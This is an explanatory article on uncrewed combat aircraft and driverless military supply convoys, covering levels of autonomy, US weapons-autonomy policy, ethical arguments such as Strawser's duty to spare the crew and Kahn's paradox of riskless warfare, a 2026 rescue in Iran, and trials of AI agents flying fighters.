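# Uncrewed combat aircraft and driverless supply convoys: the case for and against removing the crew

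## What removing the human can mean

An uncrewed combat aircraft carries weapons, sensors or jamming equipment into a fight with no pilot aboard. A driverless supply convoy is a column of military trucks with no one in some or all of the cabs. Air forces have used armed drones in war for about 25 years, and several are now developing uncrewed jets to fight beside crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its version Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) and first ordered it into production in June 2026. The US Army has spent years testing trucks that follow one another without drivers, and Ukrainian units use small ground robots to carry food and ammunition to the front.

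In debates about these machines, "taking the human out" can mean that the person leaves the vehicle, stops steering it, or stops deciding when and against whom to use force. These changes don't have to happen together. The pilot of a large military drone has left the aircraft but still flies it. An airline pilot using autopilot has stopped steering but is still in the cockpit. A warship can have a full crew aboard while one of its defensive guns picks out incoming missiles by itself.

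### The empty seat

"Uncrewed" means only that nobody is inside the vehicle. According to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022), a report for the US Congress, the Air Force adopted the word with its budget request for 2023. By then it was developing aircraft, such as the B-21 bomber, that could fly with or without a crew, and needed a term for any flight with nobody aboard.

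*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls drones "remotely crewed" rather than uncrewed, and its staffing figures support the term. The US military organises its Predator and Reaper drones in "combat lines" of four aircraft, enough to keep at least one over a target day and night. Each line needs about 49 people to run the missions and another 59 at a forward base to launch and recover the aircraft. More than half of the people who directly run a line are therefore still deployed abroad, even though the cockpit is empty.

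### Who steers

In remote operation, a person still does most of a pilot's work, but from somewhere else. The MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that carries missiles and bombs, has a remote crew of two. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, a pilot controls the aircraft and commands the mission, while a second crew member operates the sensors and guides the weapons. A team near the runway handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States controls the aircraft by satellite in between. The amount of steering varies between drones. CSIS notes that Army operators direct a related drone, the Gray Eagle, by pointing and clicking, and that it takes off and lands automatically.

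In leader-follower driving, a soldier drives the front vehicle, and the trucks behind follow it using sensors and an electronic link. The U.S. Army's *The Future is now at JRTC* describes a trial at a training centre in Louisiana in which the system linked four empty trucks to one leader. The Army's goal was nine loaded trucks behind an armoured vehicle carrying three soldiers: a driver, a vehicle commander and a gunner. The driver chooses the route and speed and deals with any problems. If the column meets an obstacle, a broken-down vehicle or an ambush, the driver can take control of the followers and drive them around it, according to Army Times' *Robot truck convoys the Army's been doing that for years* (2021).

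Under supervised autonomy, a person assigns tasks, software works out how to carry them out, and the person watches and can step in. CCA prototypes fly this way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* describes a test in which an operator on the ground sent commands for more than four hours while software on the aircraft interpreted them and did the flying. The supervisor can also be in the air. The same magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit* reports that in October 2025 the pilot of an F-22 fighter used a tablet in the cockpit to direct a drone standing in for a CCA.

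Under full autonomy, a person only sets the destination or mission and deals with the result. One of the convoy designs in RAND's *Autonomous vehicle technology may improve safety for US Army convoys* (2020) is fully autonomous, with nobody in any of the trucks.

A vehicle can move between these levels. In the U.S. Army's *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability*, an Army engineer explains that soldiers can let the same truck drive itself, drive it remotely or set it to follow a leader. The CCA programme buys the aircraft separately from its autonomy software, an approach the U.S. Air Force calls "software sold separately". Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* that six companies will compete to supply that software. A software update could therefore make the same aircraft much more autonomous.

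### Who decides to use force

Weapons have a separate scale, based on who selects the target. The usual reference is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in US military weapons. A White House memorandum ordered a revision in 2026, but the definitions here are from the 2023 text.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may pick a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An *autonomous* weapon, once someone has switched it on, can select and attack targets without further human input. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon does the same, but a person can watch it and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

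Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, or "on the loop", who can only veto one. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches the first roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and commentators often say it does. The directive calls for a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

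"Semi-autonomous" is also a broader term than it sounds. It covers a weapon that finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, ranks the ones the operator has selected, and chooses when to fire, as long as the operator chooses the target. The operator meets that condition whether they study a video feed for ten minutes or tap "yes" on a software suggestion.

Autonomous weapons in the strict sense already exist. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys enemy radars, has arguably met the definition since the early 1990s. But users may not let a weapon do everything it can. Anduril, the company behind one of the two CCA designs, also makes a small drone called the Altius that could plausibly carry out an entire attack on its own. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. That formally makes the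 Altius a semi-autonomous weapon, but a change of orders could make it autonomous.

### Four systems on three scales

| System | Who is aboard? | Who steers? | Who decides to use force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Nobody | A pilot at a distance | The remote crew, every time |
| CCA | Nobody | Software, on commands from a pilot in another aircraft or an operator on the ground | A human operator orders the attack; the aircraft carries out the firing sequence |
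| Leader-follower truck | Nobody in the followers; soldiers in the lead vehicle | Software, following a human driver | Nobody needs to: the truck is unarmed |
| Ukrainian supply robot | Nobody | Usually an operator at a distance, watching video | Nobody needs to, unless someone arms it |

A Reaper can drop bombs with no one aboard, but people fly it remotely and make every decision to fire. A truck that crossed a desert with no driver, leader or supervisor would be about as autonomous as a vehicle can be, yet it would raise no question of targeting. The Pentagon's directive accordingly exempts unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are.

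The operator of a Ukrainian supply robot usually sits under cover some way behind the front and steers by radio and camera, much as a Reaper pilot does. The robot carries water, ammunition or a wounded soldier, so like a supply truck, it doesn't use force unless it is armed. Some Ukrainian units have mounted machine guns on theirs.

Evidence about one kind of removal may not apply to another. A trial showing that driverless trucks can hold their place in a column supports a claim about driving, not about whether software can tell a soldier from a farmer. The Reaper's long record is weak support for a weapon that selects its own targets, because people control every shot the Reaper fires. Likewise, an objection to autonomous weapons does not apply to a driverless fuel truck.

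The CCA is hard to classify. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, a general praises the aircraft for carrying out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both statements can be true. In the July 2026 test, Anduril's software received the track of a simulated target, an operator told the aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft fired (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). This was plainly semi-autonomous, because the operator ordered an attack on a single target. The classification would be less clear if the pilot's parameters were an area of sky and a type of aircraft, and the announcement does not say how broad they may be.

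### Data links, jamming and "attritable" aircraft

An uncrewed vehicle and its operator depend on a data link, the radio or satellite connection that carries commands out and pictures back. Hoehn and colleagues put the range of a direct, line-of-sight link at roughly 50 miles. Beyond that, the signal must go through a satellite. This adds a delay, which is one reason a crew near the runway lands the Reaper. Crewed aircraft also use radios, but a pilot on board can still fly the plane if the radio fails.

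An enemy can jam a drone's control link with radio noise, or try to break into it and take over the aircraft. Designers can program the drone to fly home by satellite navigation if it loses the control signal, but an enemy can jam the navigation signal too.

Jamming connects the three removals, because an operator who may lose the link wants a machine that can manage without it for a while, first in steering and then perhaps in the attack itself. Just Security describes two weapons that can keep working without the link. In June 2025 Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could correct their flight path after losing the signal, though operators had still selected the targets on their screens. Russia's V2U, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly finds and selects targets without an operator, and radio jamming does not stop it. That description comes from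 Ukrainian intelligence, and Ukraine is the side under attack.

The last term, "attritable", describes a machine meant for repeated use but cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it in combat. A loitering munition, or "kamikaze drone", by contrast, destroys itself when it attacks. The acceptable price for an attritable machine depends on the buyer. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said a CCA would cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025). A third of the price of a modern fighter is still tens of millions of dollars, and a commander might hesitate to sacrifice an aircraft that expensive.

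### From target drones to uncrewed jets

The first uncrewed military aircraft in regular use were targets. In the 1930s British gunners practised on the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled biplane. The US Army's air arm experimented with remotely piloted aircraft during the Second World War, and by the 1960s the United States was flying drones for reconnaissance. Much of that work stayed secret throughout the Cold War.

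The Predator brought drones to public attention. It began in the 1990s as a surveillance aircraft and flew over Kosovo in 1999. On 21 February 2001 the Air Force test-fired a Hellfire missile from one, which Hoehn and colleagues count as the first use of a strike drone. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then created demand that the Air Force struggled to meet. The larger Reaper entered service in 2007. By CSIS's count, the two types were flying 385,000 hours a year by 2017, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined. Uncrewed supply vehicles developed more slowly. In Afghanistan the Marine Corps flew cargo to remote outposts in the K-MAX, a pilotless helicopter that could lift 6,000 pounds and that the Marines hoped would replace some ground convoys. By 2021 soldiers were testing leader-follower trucks in Louisiana.

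Since 2022, the war in Ukraine has turned ground robots from a curiosity into ordinary equipment. Uncrewed combat jets are newer. In December 2025, a Turkish Kizilelma fired an air-to-air missile at a target drone, and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit one later that month. An American Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) took a shot at a simulated target in July 2026.

### The arguments on each side

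Supporters argue that removing the crew leaves nobody in the cockpit or cab to be killed or captured. They add that an aircraft without a pilot can stay up longer and turn harder than a human body could bear. They also expect uncrewed machines to be cheaper, so a force could buy more of them and accept losing some.

Critics reply that these machines crash, lose contact with their operators and make mistakes that nobody on the spot can correct. They worry that governments will take risks with an empty aircraft that they would not take with a crewed one, and so end up in a wider war they did not intend. They also argue that a person at the scene will sometimes notice a reason not to shoot that no camera or target list would have shown.

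## The duty to spare the crew

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, made the best-known moral case for uncrewed aircraft in an article called "Moral Predators" (2010). He argued that armed forces are more than free to use drones: where a drone would serve, they have a duty to use one. In outline, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that serves no purpose.
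2. An uncrewed vehicle can do the same justified task as well as a crewed one, without risking a crew.
3. So commanders ought to send the uncrewed vehicle.

Strawser calls the opening premise the "principle of unnecessary risk". In the version quoted in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn, 2022), anyone who orders a subordinate to pursue a good goal must not expose the subordinate to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not "violate the demands of justice" or "make the world worse". Few people dispute this. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Jenkins, 2014) gives the example of a police department that sends an officer to defuse a bomb even though it has a bomb-disposal robot.

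Most of the dispute is about the words "as well". If a drone picks out the wrong people more often than a pilot would, or can't reach the target at all, then risking the pilot serves a purpose and the duty lapses. The comparison is also between two ways of doing one task that is assumed to be justified already, so Strawser's argument can't show that a strike is justified in the first place.

The duty to spare the crew does not support autonomous weapons. Strawser defended systems with a human in or on the loop and rejected those with the human out of it, according to a summary on the blog The Other Side of History. His position fits the argument, because once the pilot is out of the aircraft, letting software choose the targets doesn't protect any more pilots.

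### A missing airman in Iran

Removing the crew from a combat aircraft also spares the people who would have to search for them if it went down. The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel showed that such a search can require many people.

On 3 April a shoulder-fired missile hit an American F-15E, a two-seat strike fighter, over the mountains of Iran. The pilot and the weapons officer ejected and landed in different places. The jet was the first crewed US warplane Iran had shot down in more than five weeks of fighting, according to AFP's *'Incredibly dangerous'* (2026).

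Rescuers reached the pilot first, in daylight. In the official account, *Leaders Praise Troops Who Rescued Downed Airmen in Iran*, Vergun (2026) writes that the force had 21 aircraft and that the helicopters got him out under heavy fire "without casualties". But the top US officer, General Dan Caine, told reporters that gunfire had hit one helicopter and lightly injured its crew. Iranian fire also damaged an A-10 attack plane that was protecting the rescuers, and AFP reports that its pilot had to eject over friendly territory.

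The weapons officer was much harder to reach. His parachute partly failed, and he broke his back when he hit the ground at more than 70 miles per hour, Slayton (2026) reported in *Air Force colonel recounts 'Dude 44' rescue that put almost 100 troops*. He climbed a 7,000-foot ridge with several fractures, according to Ynet's *Broken back, no food, Iranian forces closing in* (2026). Lee and Toropin (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that Iran promised a reward to anyone who handed over the "enemy pilot". The Revolutionary Guards were looking for him too, and Axios' *Second crew member from F-15 downed in Iran rescued by U.S. forces* (2026) called the situation a nightmare scenario for the US military.

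He waited 50 hours for rescue. The United States sent 155 aircraft, many as decoys, and put almost 100 troops on the ground. Then the two transport planes that had carried in part of the force could not take off. *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course* (Stewart, Ali and Pamuk, 2026), a Reuters report, cites an official who blamed a mechanical failure. Other accounts say the planes sank into sand. The commandos waited deep inside Iran for a couple of hours until smaller aircraft collected them in waves.

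Before leaving, US troops destroyed both transports and, according to Reuters, four helicopters. Fortune (2026) reported Iranian state television's claim that Iran had shot down one transport and two helicopters. AFP valued the lost aircraft at more than $250 million.

Everyone came home alive, but commanders had risked about a hundred people on the ground to recover one, and had nearly stranded them. They had also risked a hostage crisis. If Iran had found the officer first, it would have had a prisoner to bargain with while President Trump was deciding whether to escalate the war. Washington would have had to weigh each later strike against his safety. No such crisis had occurred in this war by then, because Iran had captured no US troops.

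Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* reports that Iran brought down at least 16 Reapers during the same war. None had a crew to rescue. Their maker confirmed a price of about $16 million each, so the 16 together cost roughly as much as the aircraft lost in the F-15E incident. Houston Cantwell, a retired general who once oversaw a unit of drone pilots, told the magazine he would much rather lose "robot planes" than launch a rescue on that scale, adding that "we can't do that every day."

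The episode is good evidence that a crewed aircraft puts people at risk beyond its own crew. Pilots also die in accidents with no enemy near. The episode is much weaker evidence that an uncrewed aircraft can do the job as well. The Reaper is a slow propeller aircraft and could not have flown every mission that an F-15E flies. The loss of sixteen Reapers suggests that they survived poorly over Iran, although commanders may have sent them to places where they would not have sent a pilot.

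### Does the risk go to someone else?

Strawser's principle allows a commander to protect a crew only if doing so doesn't make the world worse, and critics have long suspected that protecting crews does make it worse. The sociologist Martin Shaw used the term "risk transfer" for the pattern in which Western forces attack without losing their own people and shift the risk to the local population.

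The usual example is NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, which killed about 500 civilians, while NATO lost no one in combat. Only about 35 percent of the bombs and missiles were "smart", and Olsthoorn cites the military ethicist Martin Cook's view that they would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that NATO killed more civilians than it needed to, including ethnic Albanians it had gone to war to protect, because it refused to fly lower or send ground troops.

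But NATO's pilots were in their aircraft, so they stayed safe by flying high, which made them less accurate. A drone can fly low and slowly without endangering a pilot, and send its operators detailed pictures while they decide. If the operators use those advantages, the trade-off between crew and civilian safety that troubled Cook and McMahan largely disappears.

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), a standard work on the ethics of war, contains a different objection. Walzer holds that soldiers must avoid killing civilians on purpose and must also take "due care" to protect them, accepting some risk to themselves. A crew flying a Reaper from Nevada can take great care but can hardly accept physical risk.

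Olsthoorn replies that it is hard to see the point of the risk if it doesn't help the civilians. Suppose a low-flying crewed jet would endanger both its pilot and the villagers below more than a drone would. Sending the jet would prove the pilot's courage but leave the villagers less safe. Walzer left out the phrase about accepting costs when he restated the rule in 2009. His demand seems most persuasive as a test of sincerity when soldiers can protect civilians only by exposing themselves to danger. It is a poor test when a safer method protects civilians better.

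A more damaging criticism is that defenders of drones compare them with the wrong alternative. They usually ask how many civilians a cruise missile or a bomber would have killed in the same attack. Andresen argues in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* that many of these attacks would not have happened without drones. The United States has used drones in populated places outside active war zones, where it could not have used another weapon. The alternative there was to hold fire, which would have put fewer civilians at risk than even a precise weapon.

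In partial reply, Jenkins argues that if drones make force easier to use, they also make it easier to use well, for example to stop a genocide, so the fault would lie with particular strikes and not with the weapon. The logic is fair, and it leaves intact Strawser's claim that if a strike is justified, it should be carried out by the safer means. In practice, though, the tools commanders have available affect what they decide to do. Whether low risk also makes war likelier is a separate dispute. Andresen's point reduces the number of real strikes to which Strawser's duty applies, most of all in the counterterrorism campaigns that made drones famous.

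Ground staff still face some risk, because enemy missiles can reach the forward bases that launch and recover Reaper drones. But crewed jets need mechanics and runways too, so drones add to this danger only if they need more people near the front, or if an enemy with no pilots to shoot at attacks the bases instead.

### The strain on remote operators

One complaint critics make about remote operation is that distance makes killing too easy for operators. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans, wrote in 1972 of "numbed" warfare, in which the attacker is so far away that the victim hardly exists for him. A drone pilot in Qatar later told the writer Peter Singer that the job was "like a video game".

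The other complaint is that the work hurts the people who do it. Olsthoorn notes that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. He also cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper teams and found that distance did not automatically make crews emotionally detached. The crew of a Tornado jet passing low over an enemy may feel less involved than a Reaper crew watching the same person on a screen. Lee's research is better evidence than one pilot's remark, and it makes the comparison with video games doubtful as a general description.

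Jenkins defends Strawser by comparing remote operators with people under fire, who are also under enormous stress and may die. An operator in a quiet room has time to check the information again before acting. If distance itself turned out to be the problem, the military could move the operators closer to the fighting.

He is probably right that an operator's distress is a smaller harm than a pilot's death, but that doesn't make the distress small. Comparing one operator with one pilot also leaves out how many people do each job, and for how long. Strawser's principle, as worded, covers only "potentially lethal" risk to the person under orders, so most psychological harm has to be counted under the vaguer condition about making the world worse. A commander who accepts the argument for sparing pilots therefore has good reason to limit operators' hours and treat their injuries, but not to put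 them back in the cockpit.

### Kahn and the licence to kill

The legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a deeper objection before Strawser's article. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), he asked why soldiers may kill one another at all. An enemy conscript may have done nothing wrong and may not even have chosen to fight. Outside war, nobody would have the right to kill him.

Kahn argues that soldiers on both sides endanger each other, so each has a kind of right of self-defence. Every army has good reason to make the danger as unequal as it can, and tries to. The paradox is that if one side removes the danger to itself completely, its soldiers can no longer appeal to self-defence. They would then need the sort of justification that police officers need, based on what a particular person has done or is about to do rather than on the uniform that person wears.

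*Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection* (2012), a direct reply to Strawser, develops a similar worry. It argues that beyond a certain level of inequality, a state may lose its justification for going to war and may be left with only some form of policing.

Strawser sees drones as the latest step in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies. Jenkins adds that cannon, long-range artillery and cruise missiles did the same, and that most people accept them. He asks what is wrong with reaching a just goal more safely. The laws of war don't require a fair fight. In his memoir of the First World War, Robert Graves described declining to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. Many readers admire him for it, but those laws would have let him fire.

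These replies deal with the complaint that drones are unsporting, but they don't fully answer Kahn, who asked what gives soldiers permission to kill. An artillery crew, unlike a Reaper operator, can expect the other side to fire back. The better answer is that the killer and the victim don't have to endanger each other personally. By early April 2026 the war with Iran had killed 13 US service members and wounded more than 300, according to Stewart and colleagues. A Reaper operator who attacked an Iranian missile launcher was in no personal danger from it, but other Americans were, and soldiers may defend their comrades as well as themselves.

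On that reading, Kahn's objection has little force against a collaborative combat aircraft flying beside crewed fighters in a war between two capable air forces, but much more against a long campaign of drone strikes on people who can't hit back at anyone on the attacking side. Anyone defending such a campaign has to show that each target threatens somebody, which is close to the police standard Kahn had in mind.

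One-sided killing can also fail militarily. A Pakistani Taliban commander claimed that every drone attack brought him three or four suicide bombers, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. But the ethicist George Lucas, who sees nothing inherently wrong with killing at no risk, also warned that public revulsion could outweigh what the strikes gained. If it does, the drone has not done the task "as well", however accurate it was.

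### Why the supply truck is an easier case

Most of these objections don't apply to a driverless fuel truck. It isn't used to kill people, so using it requires no licence to kill, and Kahn's paradox doesn't arise. Its remote operator, if it has one, doesn't kill people and watch them die. The fuel does help an army fight, but it helps just as much when a soldier drives the truck, so anything wrong with the war counts equally against both kinds of truck.

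It is also simpler to compare driverless trucks with crewed ones. Andresen could object that without drones there would often have been no strike, but an army in the field has to eat, so if no driverless truck is available it will usually send a driver, on the kind of journey that has killed many soldiers. A truck does the job "as well" if it delivers the load as reliably as a crewed one without running anyone over, and trials can measure that. For a strike aircraft, doing the job "as well" includes deciding correctly whether to attack at all, which is far harder to test.

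A driverless supply truck is close to Jenkins's bomb-disposal robot. If the truck delivers reliably and drives safely, a commander needs a reason to put a soldier in the cab, such as guarding the load or repairing a breakdown on the road. Leader-follower convoys only partly meet the duty to spare the crew, because the soldiers in the lead vehicle still travel the same dangerous road.

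## How an aircraft performs without a pilot aboard

The duty to spare the crew that Strawser describes applies only if an uncrewed aircraft can do the job as well as a crewed one. Many supporters of uncrewed aircraft think they can do it better, because their designers don't have to allow for a human body. Hoehn and colleagues argue that keeping pilots safe and comfortable now limits aircraft design more than materials or structures do.

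Removing the pilot might make an aircraft lighter, let it turn harder and keep it in the air longer. Software can fly an aircraft with a pilot aboard, so supporters' frequent claim that it can outfly a human doesn't depend on removing the pilot. In the main flight trials of AI air combat so far, a pilot sat in the cockpit while the software flew.

### What a cockpit costs

A fighter pilot needs an ejection seat, oxygen, a pressurised cabin, controls, displays and a canopy to see through. All of this adds weight and takes up room, and much of it has to go where the pilot can see out. The canopy disturbs the airflow. It also makes the aircraft harder to hide from radar, because radar waves can pass through an untreated canopy and bounce off the equipment inside.

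Removing the cockpit lets a designer build a smaller aircraft or use the space for fuel and weapons. Hoehn and colleagues add that the shape can be less stable, so the aircraft would go out of control without constant corrections. That advantage seems minor, because computers already make such corrections in crewed aircraft like the B-2 bomber.

The savings are limited because an uncrewed aircraft needs extra computers, sensors and antennas to replace the pilot, and its weapons are no smaller. The AIM-120, the radar-guided missile that both American CCAs have fired, is 12 feet long.

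The two CCAs use the freedom differently. General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance has stealthy features and an internal weapons bay, so its missiles don't add to its radar signature. Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury can carry weapons only under its wings, as Rogoway notes in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (2026). The Fury was first designed as a drone to play the enemy in training. Anduril seems to have preferred an airframe without a bay because it is simpler to build, even though it is less stealthy.

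An aircraft that can fly with or without a crew gains little from flying without one, because it still has to carry the seat and the life support. Hoehn and colleagues make this point about the B-21 bomber, and it applies equally to the converted fighters used to test AI pilots.

### Turning harder than a pilot can bear

Pilots measure the force of a turn in g, where 1 g is a person's ordinary weight. In a 9 g turn, an 80-kilogram pilot presses into the seat as if he weighed 720 kilograms. Blood drains from his head, his vision fades, and within seconds he may pass out. With training and trousers that inflate to squeeze the legs, a fit pilot can briefly bear about 9 g. Fighters such as the F-16 have roughly the same limit.

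An aircraft that makes a level turn of *n* g at speed *v* follows a circle of radius

r = v² / (g√(n² − 1)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 metres per second, the radius is about 1,030 metres in a 9 g turn and 770 metres in a 12 g turn. An aircraft that could manage 12 g would therefore turn about a quarter more tightly than one with a pilot at the limit of endurance, which would be a large advantage in a gunfight.

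Even without a pilot, the airframe and engine limit how hard an aircraft can turn. At 12 g the wings have to hold up 12 times the aircraft's weight, and each bracket has to hold 12 times the weight of the missile or fuel tank hanging from it. Strengthening them adds back some of the weight saved by removing the cockpit. The drag that comes from producing lift rises with the square of the g-force, so at the same speed and height a 12 g turn creates nearly 80 percent more of it than a 9 g turn. Unless the engine is very powerful, the aircraft slows down and soon can't turn that hard.

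Many air-to-air missiles can manoeuvre at 30 g or more, so an extra 3 g would not reliably help an aircraft evade one, which weakens the case further. A sharper turn at the right moment could still make a missile lose speed, and Hoehn and colleagues suggest that sudden high-g moves might confuse air defences designed to counter crewed aircraft.

The current American designs don't seem to pursue this advantage. The Fury uses a business-jet engine, which is much cheaper than a fighter's but can't maintain the aircraft's speed as well through a long, hard turn. The Air Force mainly wants CCAs to carry missiles and sensors alongside or ahead of crewed fighters, and for that job a low price matters more than the ability to make a 12 g turn.

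### Staying up longer

The two pilots of a B-2 have flown missions of more than 40 hours by taking turns to sleep, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter has nobody to take over. Remote crews can work in shifts and hand over the aircraft in flight, so its endurance depends on the machine. Hoehn and colleagues give the engine's lubricating oil as the final limit.

Air forces already use operators working in shifts to fly the Reaper, which can stay up for more than 24 hours. The operators can watch a house all day before anyone has to decide what to do about it. Working in shifts only helps if the aircraft can fly for longer than one shift. The Reaper can because it has long, thin wings and a fuel-efficient propeller engine, but these features also make it slow and easy to shoot down.

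CCAs give up most of that endurance for speed and small size. The US Air Force puts their combat radius, the distance they can fly out, fight and still get home, at more than 700 nautical miles. At 500 knots, a round trip of 1,400 nautical miles takes just under three hours, which any fighter pilot could endure. When a pilot in a nearby fighter directs the CCA, that pilot's stamina also limits the mission, unless someone else takes over.

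### How software learns to fight

AI pilots usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error in a simulator. Many times a second, the agent receives figures such as its speed, its height and the opponent's position, and responds with commands to the controls. It gains points for getting into a good firing position, for example, and loses points for taking a hit or flying into the ground.

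At first the agent's moves are close to random. After each batch of fights, the training program adjusts the agent's neural network so that moves that led to high scores become more likely. Formally, it looks for the policy, or rule for choosing moves, with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes distant rewards count for a little less. Adding up the whole series matters because a good move may earn nothing for a while. An agent might give up height now to get a clear shot ten seconds later.

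The German company Helsing trains its agent, Centaur, by self-play, in which it fights versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Helsing (2025) says Centaur gains decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. The Swedish manufacturer Saab, which has its own agents, has since moved to a faster computing centre. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), the new centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times, or about 114,000 years of flying, in the time the older system needed for 1,200 runs.

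An agent trained in a simulator will learn tactics that fail in the air if the simulated jet handles slightly too well or its radar never loses a target. Engineers can reduce this problem by varying the simulated conditions so the agent can't rely on one exact set. They then run the agent on the aircraft's own computers, first on the ground and finally in flight, with a pilot ready to take over. Saab's Gripen E fighter separates its mission software from the software that keeps it flying, which makes it quicker to install a new agent. The Centaur agent went from concept to first flight in less than six months.

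### The early dogfights, 2020 to 2024

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020. Eight teams entered algorithms that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights at close range, using only guns. The winner, from a small company named Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force pilot in an F-16 simulator and won all five rounds. Hoehn and colleagues report that it made aggressive, precise moves that the pilot couldn't match or wouldn't have risked. It was especially good at firing head-on as the jets closed, a shot that training rules forbid human pilots to take because the aircraft might collide.

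The software had a large advantage in the contest because it received the opponent's exact position and speed at every moment, while the pilot had to look for the other jet through a virtual-reality headset. G-force did not affect the result, because both sides flew the same simulated aircraft and the pilot, seated on the ground, felt no strain in the turns. The software won because it had better data, aimed and manoeuvred better, and flew without regard to the risk of crashing.

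DARPA and the Air Force next put AI agents in the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. In September 2023, the AI flew it in a mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, with a pilot aboard the X-62A as a failsafe. DARPA did not publish a score. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an AI-controlled F-16 as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour, as Copp reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (2024).

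These flights showed that an agent could handle a real fighter at high speed close to another aircraft, but without a score they couldn't show that it fought better than a pilot. DARPA also planned to limit the agent to flying the manoeuvres, while a person chose the targets, the weapons and the overall approach.

### Trials beyond visual range

Fighters now mostly shoot at each other from beyond visual range, often tens of miles apart, and detect each other only through sensors. Saab chose this kind of fighting for its first AI trials because the company considers it the most important part of air combat, citing the air war in Ukraine as evidence.

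On 28 May and 3 June 2025, pilots over the Baltic Sea handed control of a Gripen E to an AI system, Centaur. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that by the third flight Centaur's opponent was a Gripen D with a human pilot. Centaur tracked it with the Gripen E's own sensors, manoeuvred for position and told the pilot when to fire simulated missiles. The testers varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle of approach. An early-warning radar aircraft sent targeting data to both sides. In some runs the testers switched off the command data, which Saab (2025) describes as a test of the system's robustness.

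Accounts of the first two flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with 'Centaur'* (2025) says the companies conducted them "via a simulator", while Saab says a real Gripen flew all three. Perhaps the aircraft was real and its opponent simulated. Only the third flight clearly matched Centaur against a human in the air.

Centaur faced a harder test than the AlphaDogfight winner because it had to work with real sensors on a real aircraft. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with Centaur, told reporters that "it is not a given" that a pilot would beat an opponent with AI support. Helsing describes Centaur's ability to control an aircraft on complex missions as "human-level". It is difficult to tell how well Centaur performed, because both companies hope to sell the technology and Helsing announced no score that would let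 outsiders check their claims.

Saab revealed in November 2026 that it had also been flying its own agents on the Gripen E for about two years. The agents have practised fighting beyond visual range, denying an area to an enemy and assessing the damage after an attack. One of them controlled the jet by itself in long-range combat scenarios, according to *Saab unveils AI agents for future fighters, tested aboard Gripen E* (Kolibowski, 2026), which is based on Saab's press material. Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational use and that the customer was responsible for the delay, but he thought Sweden might need between months and several years to bring them into service.

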